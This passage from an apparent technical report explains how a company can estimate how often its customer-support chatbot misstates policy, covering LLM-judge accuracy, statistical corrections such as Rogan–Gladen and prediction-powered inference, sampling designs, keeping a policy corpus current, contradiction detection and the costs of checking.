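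The planted errors also came from altered passages rather than from the models' own misunderstandings. The judge saw the original text, so it had no particular reason to repeat the error. But a chatbot that misreads "within 30 days" may misread it the same way when it acts as the judge. A second model is therefore a sensible precaution for ambiguous rules, though a company has little reason to rule out using the same model to answer customers and check those answers for ordinary contradictions.

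### Do stronger models solve the problem?

Judges have improved. Gharsallah and colleagues describe a 2024 benchmark on which judges missed planted faults in more than half of cases on average. In *ReFACT* (Wang, Preiß and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o correctly classified 67% of scientific answers as right or subtly wrong, where guessing would get 50%. When the tested models tried to locate the errors, 61% of their wrong guesses pointed to unrelated text, often a prominent technical term. The 2026 judges in Eval-Pair Matrix cited one of the altered passages in 94–98.5% of their flags. Those judges had source passages to work from and the ReFACT models didn't, so only part of the difference reflects progress.

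GPT-6 Astra, the newest judge with a published false-approval rate on general claims, still approved 14.1% of unsupported claims in Do Rosario and Atef's comparison. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested whether judges notice when an answer relies on a replaced clause. On one group of errors, where judges could see both the old and new versions, one judge caught none and another caught 92%, though each figure is based on only six to nine clauses. Adding a status record that failed to mention the replacement lowered the best judge's rate to 67% and another's from 41% to 7%. Even a better model can therefore fail if the reference contains a mistake.

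Checkers have also improved unevenly across the eight kinds of misstatement. They do best on errors that contradict a sentence in the source. The results for hedges come mainly from small judge models, and those for omissions from older ones, so it is uncertain how well the latest frontier models handle either.

Stronger models also make better chatbots. A checker would then have fewer errors to catch, but a larger share of them could be the invented promises that Mohammadi's judge usually missed. In Khairy and colleagues' search for difficult questions, GPT-5.2 failed on 5.2% of the questions and the smaller GPT-4.1 mini on 15.3%. Invented or overly specific commitments made up 16% of GPT-5.2's failures, compared with 10% of GPT-4.1 mini's.

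### Planting errors in a company's own replies

A company can measure which kinds of misstatement its own checker misses without waiting for a better benchmark. It starts with a few hundred replies that someone who knows the policy has confirmed are correct. A model or a person then rewrites each reply to include one of the eight kinds of misstatement. The company runs its checker on both versions and calculates paired discrimination separately for each kind.

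The edits need checking too, because an edit that leaves the reply true will make the checker look worse than it is. People confirmed only 246 of the 288 edits that Chen and colleagues had designed to make claims stronger. Each kind of misstatement should appear in many wordings, since Mohammadi's judge caught one invented sentence every time and almost never caught the others. The test should also include harmless rewrites, to show whether the checker flags any change, even one that keeps the meaning.

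*Verdict Without the Rule* (2026) proposes a companion test that changes the rule instead of the reply. The tester deletes the rule, swaps it for one on another subject, or changes "must" to "must not", and checks whether the verdict changes. If a judge still marks "you have 30 days" as supported after the tester deletes the returns rule from its prompt, the judge is probably relying on what shops usually do.

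A planted-error test shows which misstatements a checker can catch, but not how often the chatbot makes them. Mohammadi had the 14B model act as the support agent in 60 cases. The rule-based checker found faults in 13, all because the agent had stopped too early, which is one of the six kinds of error in the planted set. That checker couldn't detect invented promises, so nobody knows how many the agent made.

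## Estimating how often the chatbot misstates policy

The share of a month's replies that the checker flags is a simple but rough estimate of the chatbot's error rate. It can be several times too high because it includes false alarms, though it also leaves out wrong replies that the checker approved.

**Sensitivity** is the share of wrong replies that the checker flags, and **specificity** is the share of correct replies that it passes. A checker with 85% sensitivity and 95% specificity passes 15% of wrong replies and flags 5% of correct ones. The two terms swap meanings in papers that count "correct" as the result to detect, such as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025).

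Suppose the kettle shop's chatbot sends 10,000 replies in a month, 2% of them are wrong, and the checker has the sensitivity and specificity above.

| | Wrong replies | Correct replies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 170 | 490 | 660 |
| Passed | 30 | 9,310 | 9,340 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Only about 26% of the flags are right, and the 6.6% flag rate is more than three times the true error rate. Correct replies outnumber wrong ones 49 to 1, so even a low false alarm rate produces more false flags than correct ones.

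Pinterest has the same problem when it estimates what share of views goes to content that breaks its rules. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of content breaks a rule and the model wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of its flags are false (*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, 2026). They therefore tune the model's prompt mainly to reduce false alarms, while keeping sensitivity above a minimum.

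Raw flag rates can also be too low. Lee and colleagues show that the direction of the bias depends on the true error rate. For the shop's checker, the two kinds of mistake cancel out when 25% of replies are wrong, and above that the flag rate understates the error rate. Flag rates also make changes look smaller than they are. If the share of wrong replies rose by half, from 2% to 3%, the flag rate would rise only from 6.6% to 7.4%.

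A checker that agrees closely with people still needs correcting. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) simulated comparisons between systems of equal quality. In one setting, a judge with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 produced a statistically significant difference about 37% of the time, instead of the expected 5%.

### Correcting the flag rate

The flag rate combines correct flags and false alarms:

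flag rate = error rate × sensitivity + (1 − error rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the error rate gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for screening tests:

error rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the shop, this is (0.066 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.016 / 0.80, or 2%.

The correction works well here only because the example gives the exact specificity. If the shop's estimate of specificity were off by one or two percentage points, the same 6.6% flag rate would give a very different result.

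| Assumed specificity | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|
| 93% | −0.5%, which is impossible |
| 94% | 0.8% |
| 95% | 2.0% |
| 96% | 3.2% |
| 97% | 4.4% |

Sensitivity affects the estimate much less. Assuming a sensitivity of 75% instead of 85% raises the estimate only to 2.3%, and assuming 95% lowers it to 1.8%. The shop would need people to label about 1,800 correct replies to know the specificity to within one percentage point.

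Dobi and colleagues don't correct their figures when false alarms are negligible. As a rule of thumb, they apply the correction once the false-alarm rate reaches a tenth of the measured rate. The shop's false-alarm rate is 5% and its flag rate is 6.6%, so it is far past that point.

Lee and colleagues show that a company can measure the checker's sensitivity and specificity once and reuse them each month, even if the chatbot's error rate changes, as long as the checker still recognises wrong and correct replies as well as it did before. A new chatbot model can change how well the checker does this. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two models' answers to biology exam questions. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but an estimate that used one set of judge error rates for both models put it 33 points behind, because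 the judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's. A company that replaces its chatbot's model therefore needs new human labels.

### Choosing which replies people label

To measure the checker's sensitivity and specificity, the company draws replies at random, and someone who knows the policy labels each one wrong or correct. The labeller needs the reference corpus and the case record but shouldn't see the checker's verdict. Arawjo warns against measuring with the same labels the company used to improve the checker's prompt, because they will make the checker look better than it is.

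The sample has to include replies that the checker passed. Reviewers who read only the flagged replies could find the 170 wrong ones but not the 30 that the checker passed, so they couldn't calculate the checker's sensitivity.

Random samples contain few wrong replies. In 1,000 of the shop's replies, people would find about 20 wrong ones. If the checker had flagged 17 of those, its sensitivity could be from about 62% to 97%. Planting errors in correct replies provides more cases, but the chatbot's own errors may be easier or harder to catch than the planted ones.

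A more efficient plan samples flagged and passed replies separately. Suppose people label 300 of the shop's flagged replies and find 77 wrong, then label 700 of the passed replies and find two wrong. Each result counts in proportion to its group's share of all replies:

0.066 × 77/300 + 0.934 × 2/700 = 1.7% + 0.3% = 2.0%

This estimate doesn't need the checker's sensitivity or specificity. Each additional wrong reply among the 700 would raise it by 0.13 percentage points, so a second person should look at any doubtful label in that group.

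*Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (2026) describes a plan of this kind for checking redacted documents. A language model had assessed 4,879 documents, and the researchers chose 103 of them for human review. Short documents had a 3.8% chance of selection and long ones a 0.7% chance, so each short document in the sample represents 26 short documents and each long one represents 140 long ones. The researchers then combined the human labels with the model's assessments, accounting for the selection chances.

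When items have unequal chances of being sampled, a few heavily weighted ones can dominate the result and make the estimate less precise. Dobi and colleagues measure this loss with the effective sample size, which is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. By this measure, the 103 documents give an estimate for the whole collection about as precise as 56 equally weighted ones would. Unequal sampling is worthwhile when it finds enough additional errors to make up for the lost precision, as it does in the kettle-shop example.

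### Combining human labels with the checker's verdicts

Prediction-powered inference uses a small human-labelled sample to correct the checker's flag rate on a much larger set of replies. It measures how far the checker's flag rate in the sample exceeds the error rate the human labellers found there, then subtracts that difference from the flag rate on the other replies.

Suppose the shop draws 1,000 replies at random, and they happen to contain more errors than usual. People mark 2.4% of them wrong, and the checker flags 7.6%. The checker flags 6.6% of the other 9,000 replies. The estimate is 6.6% − (7.6% − 2.4%), or 1.4%.

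That overcorrects. The sample contained one percentage point more flags than the other replies, but most flags are false alarms, so this says little about how many more errors it contained. A refined version, PPI++, gives the checker less weight:

error rate = human error rate in the sample + λ × (flag rate elsewhere − flag rate in the sample)

With λ = 1, this is ordinary prediction-powered inference, and with λ = 0 the estimate doesn't use the checker's results. Formulas in Chen, Lu and colleagues' *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) give a best λ of about 0.23 for the shop. This is close to the difference between the share of wrong replies among those flagged (26%) and among those passed (0.3%). The estimate is then 2.4% + 0.23 × (6.6% − 7.6%), or about 2.2%.

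The table compares five ways to use 1,000 human labels on the shop's 10,000 replies. The margins of error are approximate, and all but the last come from Chen, Lu and colleagues' formulas or the standard formula for a random sample.

| Method | 95% margin around the 2% estimate |
|---|---|
| Random human labels, ignoring the checker | ±0.9 points |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | ±1.8 points |
| Ordinary prediction-powered inference | ±1.5 points |
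| PPI++ | ±0.8 points |
| 300 flagged and 700 passed replies, labelled separately | ±0.5 points |

Two of the four methods that use the checker give less precise estimates than ignoring it, because the checker's false alarms add more uncertainty than its correct flags remove. Lee and colleagues derive how accurate a judge must be for the Rogan–Gladen correction to give a more precise estimate than human labels alone. At a 2% error rate, the judge's sensitivity and specificity would both have to be about 98%. They assessed seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two answers, and none was accurate enough at that task for any error rate.

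Arawjo gives a formula for how much a judge adds to a random sample of human labels:

effective labels = human labels / (1 − ρ² × (1 − human labels / all replies))

Here ρ² is the squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels. Arawjo recommends a value of at least 0.4 and considers a judge below 0.2 not worth using. The shop's checker has a ρ² of about 0.20, so using it with 1,000 human labels gives an estimate about as precise as 1,220 human labels would give alone. If 20% of replies were wrong, the same checker's ρ² would be about 0.62, and the estimate would be about as precise as one from 2,250 labels. A checker can therefore catch most errors and still improve the estimate only slightly when errors are rare.

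Arawjo also suggests at least 30 human labels for each system, but 30 is far too few for rare errors. At a 2% error rate, a sample of 30 replies has about a 55% chance of containing no wrong replies.

When labels are scarce, a company can also limit how far the estimated sensitivity and false-alarm rate may differ from what the labelled sample suggests. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, found that such limits reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9%, or up to about 30% when they also grouped replies by the judge's confidence. The limits make the estimate steadier, but they bias it if the true rates lie outside them.

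Sometimes a company only needs to know whether the error rate is below a limit. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) provides a test for this. If exactly 3% of the shop's replies were wrong, the checker would flag 7.4%. The actual flag rate of 6.6% is lower, but the test also has to allow for chance and for error in the measured sensitivity and specificity. With human labels for 1,000 randomly chosen replies, the flag rate would have to be below about 6.1% to show that fewer than 3% of replies are wrong, so the shop fails the test even though its true error rate is 2%. If it knew the checker's sensitivity and specificity exactly, a flag rate below 7.0% would be enough, and it would pass.

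Both Fiedler and Arawjo publish checklists for reporting such results. A company should report which correction it used, how many replies people labelled, how it chose those replies, and which judge model and prompt it used. It should also report confidence intervals for the error rate and for the checker's sensitivity and specificity.

### When reviewers find no errors

If a check of 300 random replies finds no errors, the chatbot's error rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. At a 1% error rate, 300 random replies would all be correct about 5% of the time, because 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. For other sample sizes, the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of replies, so showing that fewer than 0.1% are wrong takes about 3,000 replies without an error.

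This limit assumes that people read every reply in the sample. If they read only the replies the checker flagged, and the checker's sensitivity is 85%, the limit rises to about 1.2%.

The same reasoning applies to a checker's false alarms. In the simulated refund tests, Mohammadi's main judge flagged none of 100 clean runs, but by a slightly stricter calculation its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.6%. If 5% of runs were faulty, anywhere from 55% to 100% of its flags could then be correct.

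According to Meta's *Prevalence*, when violations are too rare to estimate, the company publishes only an upper limit, such as "no more than 4 of every 10,000 views". A company whose reviewers find no misstatements should also report an upper limit, such as "less than 1%", instead of "0%".

### What to count, and errors that come in groups

The error rate depends on whether the company counts claims, replies or conversations. Suppose 1,000 conversations contain 4,000 replies and 12,000 policy claims, and 60 of the claims are wrong, each in a different conversation. Then 0.5% of claims, 1.5% of replies and 6% of conversations are wrong.

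Conversations are usually the best unit for the main figure, because counting them shows how many customers the chatbot misinformed. Meta similarly counts views of harmful posts rather than the posts. Claims are more useful for finding which rules the chatbot gets wrong, though the number of claims depends on the extractor. The company has to measure sensitivity and specificity for the same unit as the figure, because a checker that raises few false alarms per claim can raise many per conversation.

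Errors also tend to come in groups. If the returns page gives the wrong deadline, every reply that draws on it may be wrong. A random sample of individual replies still gives a valid estimate for the month it came from. But suppose reviewers save time by reading 30 whole conversations of ten replies each. If errors usually affect all the replies in a conversation or none, those 300 replies count as only about 30 independent observations. Even if reviewers found no errors, the true error rate could then be nearly 10%. A good result for one month also doesn't rule out a faulty page the next month.

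Grouping also affects the measured sensitivity. Mohammadi's 50 runs with invented promises used only four different sentences, so an interval that treats the runs as independent is too narrow.

Fiedler recommends accounting for grouping with a bootstrap that matches the design of the evaluation. If the shop sampled whole conversations, software would repeatedly draw conversations from that sample, allowing repeats, and recalculate the error rate each time. The middle 95% of those rates forms the confidence interval. The shop should also report how many separate causes it found, because 200 wrong replies from one page need a different fix from 200 with unrelated causes.

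### When human labellers disagree

All these methods treat the human labels as correct, and Lee and colleagues explicitly assume that people have already settled any disagreements. Meta sometimes has two people review an item, with a third making the decision when the two disagree. Dobi and colleagues compare their model with the majority vote of three people.

Labellers sometimes mark correct replies as wrong too, which matters most when errors are rare. If they do this to 1% of correct replies, a true error rate of 2% will appear to be almost 3%. A second person should therefore check every reply marked wrong, along with a random sample of those marked correct. Without that sample, the second check could only lower the estimate, because it would not find errors the first labeller missed.

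A majority vote among labellers can hide the fact that a policy is unclear. Suppose two people label 1,000 replies, agree that 16 are wrong, and disagree about 12 because the returns policy is unclear. The shop could report that between 1.6% and 2.8% of replies are wrong, depending on how it interprets the policy. Someone with authority over the policy should then decide what it means, so that labellers can apply it consistently the next month.

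### Weighting errors by harm

An error rate counts a small mistake about postage the same as a false promise of a $400 refund. Suppose a shop tests two chatbots on 10,000 conversations each. Each minor misstatement costs the customer $2, each serious one costs $400, and no conversation contains more than one misstatement.

| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Minor misstatements | 190 | 80 |
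| Serious misstatements | 10 | 40 |
| Conversations with a misstatement | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| Total cost to customers | $4,380 | $16,160 |

Chatbot B has the lower error rate, but its errors cost customers nearly four times as much as A's. Chatbot A scores better under any weighting that counts a serious misstatement at least four times as much as a minor one. The shop should choose its weights before it sees the results and publish the unweighted counts too.

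Weighted figures need larger samples because they depend on a few serious errors. In 1,000 random conversations, the shop would expect to find about one serious misstatement by A and four by B, and chance alone could easily produce that difference. Dobi and colleagues handle a similar problem by sampling content with many views or a high risk score more often, then weighting the results to correct for the uneven sampling. They also give every item at least a small chance of selection. The shop could sample conversations about expensive orders ten times as often as others and count each one a tenth as much.

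The weights should reflect what customers lose, not only what the company pays. If the chatbot wrongly tells a customer that they don't qualify for a refund, the customer may give up. The shop would give that error no weight if it based its weights on compensation payments.

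## Keeping the reference corpus current and what it costs

An estimated error rate depends on the reference corpus, which can become wrong within a month. The kettle shop might shorten its return period, or leave a free-postage offer on its website after the offer ends. It might update the American delivery page but forget the Canadian one. A help article might still promise refunds within five days when the terms now allow ten. Staff might routinely accept returns two days late, although no document permits it.

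Many companies are behind on this work. In a survey of 187 customer-service leaders by the research firm Gartner (2024), 61% had a backlog of articles to edit, and more than a third had no formal process for revising outdated ones.

An outdated entry causes different errors depending on which text the chatbot used. In the earlier example, the return period fell from 30 days to 14 for orders placed on or after 1 June. Suppose a customer who ordered on 2 June asks how long they have to return the order.

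| Chatbot's source | Checker's entry | Chatbot's reply | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New page | Old | "14 days" (correct) | False alarm |
| Old page | New | "30 days" (wrong) | The checker catches the error |
| Old page | Old | "30 days" (wrong) | False approval |

Staff will probably notice the false alarms from an outdated entry, because it suddenly produces a lot of flags, but its false approvals produce no flags. People who label a sample of replies will also miss the error if they rely on the same outdated page, so the estimated error rate won't reflect it. Whoever is responsible for the policy should therefore confirm the checker's entries, even if the chatbot and the checker share a database.

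### How models handle outdated documents

Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 questions whose correct answers had changed, in medicine, law, software and the policies of online platforms. They gave models an outdated document and counted how often it overturned an answer the model had got right without it. When the prompt told four open-weight models to follow the document, it overturned 17–91% of their correct answers, depending on the model and the subject. Without that instruction, it still overturned 30% of a Llama model's correct answers and 37% of a Qwen model's. GPT-5.5, a much stronger model, changed 74 of 83 correct medical answers to wrong ones. Outdated documents may mislead a support chatbot even more often, because it is unlikely to have learned a particular shop's return period in training.

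Adding a date to the document helped only a little. For 50 of the questions, Ahmed and colleagues showed models the same old document with two different current dates, one before the rule changed and one after, and the models' answers changed little. When the prompt also stated when the document had stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched to the new answer in all 50 cases. Llama 3.1 70B switched in 47 when a sentence gave the end date and in all 50 when a table did. The end date in a corpus entry is therefore more useful to a large model than the publication date.

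An incomplete record of document replacements can also mislead a judge, as it did with the replaced clauses. The main test in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* used 48 internet standards that newer ones had replaced. Each judge could read both versions and had to decide whether an answer cited a document that was still in force. With a correct record of replacements, the judges caught at least 47 of the 48 outdated citations. The researchers then deleted half the replacements from the record, so it listed 24 outdated documents as still in force.

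| Judge | Caught without a record, of 24 | With the incomplete record | With the same record and a warning that it is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 |

All four judges also caught fewer errors when the researchers deleted a different random half. The warning restored most of the lost catches for three judges, but it also brought back false alarms. GPT-5.5 wrongly rejected 8 of 48 citations to documents that a newer one had amended but not replaced, compared with none before the warning. So adding the new rule isn't enough for a company, because if the old entry is still marked "in force", a judge may rely on that status even when it is also given the new rule.

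### Finding contradictions between documents

Software can look for conflicting rules before a customer runs into them, but the number of comparisons grows quickly with the number of clauses. With 1,755 clauses, there are about 1.5 million pairs. *CLASH* (As Sami, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reduces the number of pairs to check. A model first adds a sentence to each clause explaining what it covers and whom it applies to, then writes an imaginary clause that would contradict it. The system searches for real clauses that resemble both the original and the imaginary one. In a local government's personnel policies, this left about 31,000 pairs, which GPT-5 mini reduced to 490. A second model then judged each remaining pair along with the five clauses before and after each clause in its source document.

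These policies contained 100 planted contradictions. GPT-5.1 found 76 of them and raised five false alarms. Without the surrounding clauses, it found 81 but raised 29 false alarms, often because an exception was in the missing text. These counts leave out some mismatched pairs that involved a planted clause, so a company might see more false alarms. The models that As Sami and colleagues tested found 82–94% of contradictions within a document but only 55–59% of those between documents, such as a help article that conflicts with the terms.

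The system also found five contradictions that nobody had planted, three in a university's regulations and two in US federal personnel policies. For example, one university regulation denies employees without permanent status any right to contest a dismissal, but another lets them file a grievance if the university misapplies a regulation.

In *Policy Central*, Baker, Kuo and Pollas (2026) had similar results with real conflicts in about 84 policy documents from a US police department, which is piloting their system. When given the two conflicting sections, the system recognised 23 of 26 conflicts. When it had to find the pairs itself, it caught 16, and only about 40% of the conflicts it reported were real. The labels are less certain than in a planted test, because models wrote them and people checked only the disputed ones.

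The scans are cheap enough to run after every edit. Comparing one procedure with two others cost $1.60 and took two and a half minutes. A quick scan of nearly the whole library cost about $13, but it compared only sections with similar wording. It can therefore miss conflicts such as one between a rule that narcotics officers never wear uniform off duty and another that officers must wear it on extra-duty jobs. Edits also change which sections the quick scan compares, so its count of problems can stay level while staff are fixing them. For this reason, Baker and colleagues use the slower, exhaustive comparison to check whether a revision worked.

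A company shouldn't expect to remove every contradiction. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (2025) estimates that about 3.3% of facts in Wikipedia conflict with something else on the site.

### Staff practice that isn't in the documents

Comparing documents with each other can't reveal a practice that none of them mentions. In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026) looked for such practices in T-Tech's support for a customer referral programme. They used an agent based on GPT-5.2 to split 2,760 staff replies into 8,680 factual claims and check them against the company's documents and customer records.

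The sources fully supported 74.8% of the claims. Of the remaining claims, about 1,130 depended on missing or incomplete customer data, about 580 on general rules that weren't in the documents, and about 480 on service practice, such as whether staff could reconsider a decision. In one case, a staff member had told a customer that a status would update within 96 hours. The documents didn't include that limit, so an editor added it.

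An unsupported claim isn't always a gap in the documents. In a test on 100 examples, the agent found 90% of the gaps, but a third of its flags were wrong. Manual review suggested that up to about 5% of the inspected examples contained staff errors. Editors at T-Tech therefore searched other company documents before adding anything, and asked the responsible team if they found no answer. The kettle shop should do the same with its late returns, since the returns manager may want to make the extra two days official or have staff stop allowing them.

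### Updating an entry step by step

Ideally, before a change like the shop's move from 30 days to 14 takes effect, the returns manager tells whoever maintains the corpus. As a backup, software can compare each day's policy pages with saved copies, list entries that are about to expire, and report any entry that suddenly gets many flags.

Later messages from staff can also show that a policy has changed. *Help Without Being Asked* (2026) describes an on-call support system in which a model compares an earlier answer with the conversation that followed, then keeps, deletes or updates the entries the answer was based on. When a staff message contradicts a refund policy, the question should instead go to the returns manager, because the staff member may have made a mistake or a one-off exception.

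Next, the maintainer has to find every affected entry. Searching for "30 days" will find the main rule, but a gift guide might use the phrase "a month" and a Canadian page might repeat the American terms. The maintainer should also follow the links to exceptions and run a contradiction scan on the new text. Some matches, such as a 30-day warranty on spare parts, will need no change.

The returns manager then settles anything the announcement left open, such as whether loyalty members keep their 60 days, or which period applies to the replacement if a customer ordered a kettle in May and exchanges it in June. The newest document won't always have the answer. *DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025) recommends preferring the most recent source when older ones are out of date. That works for a question like how many planets astronomers have discovered, but the shop's new page doesn't apply to orders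 placed before June.

The maintainer therefore limits the old entry to orders placed up to 31 May and links it to its replacement, which covers orders from 1 June. *Enabling Self-Improving Agents to Learn at Test Time With Human-In-The-Loop Guidance* (2025) gives an example of such a link, in which an old rule receives the status "Superseded by Rule_123" and the date of the edit. That date can't replace the effective date, which may be weeks later. A promotion's entry should include its end date from the start, so that nobody has to remember to remove it.

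Before the new entry goes live, the shop runs a fixed set of test claims through the whole checker, including the search. Each test includes the facts of a case and the verdict the returns manager expects. These tests use a conversation on 5 June.

| Claim | Customer | Order date | Expected verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You have 30 days" | Not a member | 28 May | Supported |
| "You have 14 days" | Not a member | 28 May | Contradicted |
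| "You have 30 days" | Not a member | 2 June | Contradicted |
| "You have 14 days" | Not a member | 2 June | Supported |
| "You have 60 days" | Loyalty member | 2 June | Supported |

The set should also cover topics that the change doesn't affect, such as postage and warranties, because a postage verdict that changes after an edit to the return period indicates an error. *VeriWeave Govern* (2026) proposes comparing decisions under the old and new policies before activating the new one, to see which cases would become allowed, denied or subject to review.

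These tests can also show whether the judge applies the new rule. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced correct reference answers with plausible wrong ones and told judges to grade against them. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 8 to 22 percentage points across four sets of questions, because it often relied on its training instead of the reference. GPT-5's fell by 1.3 points at most. Shop policies are less familiar to a model than the facts in that test, but a judge might well have learned an old minimum wage or a famous retailer's former return period in training.

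Past transcripts need rechecking only if the checker used a wrong entry at the time. If a new rule takes effect on 1 June and the shop updates the corpus that day, May's verdicts still stand. If the shop doesn't update it until 9 June, it should recheck all replies from 1 to 8 June about orders placed under the new rule, including replies that passed, and correct any error rate it has already reported. This is much easier if the checker logs which version of which entry it used for each verdict. Rechecking 8,000 replies at one cent each would cost $80.

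### What upkeep costs

Few companies have published how much staff time this work takes. Stoianov and colleagues report 1–5 hours to prepare and start their check of staff replies, 8 hours to analyse the report, an estimated five days to revise the documents, and about a week to build tools for looking up customer data. If these are full working days, the total is roughly 90 hours for one subject, starting from ten existing documents. Neither this total nor the hours for reviewing Ryanair's refund rules include the time needed to handle a later policy change, which matters more for a long-running check.

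A company can estimate the total with its own figures:

total cost = set-up hours × hourly wage + months × (changes per month × hours per change × hourly wage + replies per month × cost per check)

Suppose the shop makes 40 policy changes a month, and each takes 1.5 hours of staff time at $60 an hour. Upkeep then costs $3,600 a month. Checking 100,000 replies a month at one cent each, about the price of a language-model judge, costs another $1,000. With 90 hours of set-up, the first year costs $60,600, of which $43,200 is upkeep.

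| Illustrative case | Upkeep per month | Checks per month | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All topics | $3,600 | $1,000 | $4,600 |
| Checks at half the price | $3,600 | $500 | $4,100 |
| One hour per change instead of 1.5 | $2,400 | $1,000 | $3,400 |
| Ten times as many replies | $3,600 | $10,000 | $13,600 |
| High-harm topics only | $1,350 | $400 | $1,750 |

For a desk of this size, making updates faster saves more than finding a cheaper judge. Above 360,000 replies a month, the checks cost more than the upkeep, so the judge's price matters more. In either case, skipping updates costs more than it saves. If one outdated entry causes 2,000 false alarms and staff spend two minutes on each, the shop pays about $4,000 for 67 hours of work, which is more than a month's upkeep.

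The last row of the table is based on the assumption that refunds, prices and legal rights account for 15 of the 40 changes and 30,000 of the replies. Upkeep then costs $1,350 and the checks cost $300. Sorting all 100,000 replies by topic adds $100, at a tenth of a cent each. The sorting has to cover every claim in a reply, because a reply about descaling a kettle might also include a promise of a refund.

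This saves $2,850 a month, but the shop no longer catches errors in the other 70,000 replies. Checking a topic is worth the money if:

replies × error rate × share of errors caught × average harm > upkeep + cost of checks

If 1% of those 70,000 replies are wrong and the checker catches 85% of the errors, it catches 595 a month. At $2 of harm each, that prevents at most $1,190 of harm, so checking only high-harm topics is cheaper. But if just five of the 595 would each have cost a customer $400, the total rises to $3,180 and the full check is worth paying for. The shop should therefore have people periodically read a random sample of the unchecked replies. Checking only high-harm topics also saves less if the chatbot uses the same entries, because the shop has to keep those current anyway.

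### Plain text, structured entries and formal rules

The format of the corpus affects how long it takes to record and test each policy change. Whatever the format, someone also has to notice the change and settle its details. The hours in this table are assumptions for illustration.

| | Plain text | Structured entries | Formal rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work after a change | Replace the page and save the old version | Close the old entry, add the new one and review linked exceptions | Edit the rule and often its variables, then run the tests |
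| Faults that software can detect | Few, beyond unexpected edits | Missing or overlapping dates, expired offers | Contradictory rules, unused variables |
| Likely mistake | The judge applies the new page to an old order | The maintainer overlooks an exception | The solver strictly applies a mistranslated rule |
| Hours per change | 0.5 | 1.5 | 4 |
| Cost of 40 changes | $1,200 | $3,600 | $9,600 |

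Formal rules can turn a small policy change into a larger job. Cutting 30 days to 14 seems to require only a new number. But because the change covers only orders from 1 June, the rule also needs a variable for the order date:

canReturn = (orderedBeforeJune and daysSinceDelivery ≤ 30) or (not orderedBeforeJune and daysSinceDelivery ≤ 14) or (isMember and daysSinceDelivery ≤ 60)

Bayless and colleagues explain that a reviewer using Amazon's system can describe a faulty rule in ordinary language and have a model repair it. The reviewer doesn't have to write logic, but someone still has to test the repaired rule.

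A company can mix formats. If five of the 40 monthly changes affect formal rules, such as those for fees and deadlines, and the rest affect structured entries, upkeep costs $4,350 a month, or $750 more than with structured entries alone. Plain text is a reasonable choice for a short policy that rarely changes, as long as the company keeps the old versions and records the date each one stopped applying.

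## Where the check runs and what happens to a flagged reply

A company can run a checker on simulated conversations before it releases a chatbot, on each live reply before the customer sees it, or on stored transcripts afterwards.

| | Before release | Before each reply is sent | On stored transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can prevent | Errors that a new prompt, model or policy page would introduce | A false statement to this customer | Repeats of an error, and some of the harm from the first one |
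| Time available | Minutes or hours | A second or two | Hours or days |
| Tolerable false alarms | Many, if a developer reads the failures | Few, because each one delays or withholds a correct reply | As many as reviewers have time to read |
| Who acts on a flag | The developer | Software, or an employee who takes over the chat | A reviewer, who may contact the customer or the policy's owner |

### Before release

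*A simulation and evaluation flywheel to develop LLM chatbots at scale* (Warne, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes how DoorDash, a food-delivery company, tests its support chatbot in simulation. A language model turns old support transcripts into scenarios, each with a customer's story, temperament and goal. A model then plays the customer, while mock tools supply order details and refund decisions. Running more than 200 conversations takes under five minutes. Language-model judges then grade the conversations pass or fail. Before using each judge, staff revise its prompt until its grades match human labels closely enough.

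Human reviewers had noticed the chatbot misreading data fields and suggesting policies that didn't exist. The engineers suspected raw logs in the prompt were distracting it, so they replaced the logs with a structured summary of the case and tried dozens of versions in simulation. They report 90% fewer hallucinations in simulation and say the result carried over to live use. But they used the judge's pass rate to decide when to stop, and they monitor the live chatbot with the same evaluations, so both results could leave out errors the judge misses.

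Warne and colleagues mention 99.9% as a possible target for the pass rate. Confirming it would take about 3,000 simulated conversations without a failure, or 75 minutes at DoorDash's speed. The result would apply only to the kinds of customers simulated.

### Before a reply is sent

DoorDash had earlier built a live check for its courier support chatbot. In *Path to high-quality LLM-based Dasher support automation*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2024) explain that a more sophisticated model was too slow and expensive to check every reply, so a cheaper test runs first. It compares the reply with segments of the relevant help articles and passes it if the match is close. Otherwise, a language model checks whether the articles support the reply, whether it fits the conversation and whether it complies with company policy. If the reply fails, the chatbot can try again or the system can hand the chat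 to a person. DoorDash reports that the check cut hallucinations by 90% and potentially severe compliance issues by 99%, but it gives no counts or false-alarm rate.

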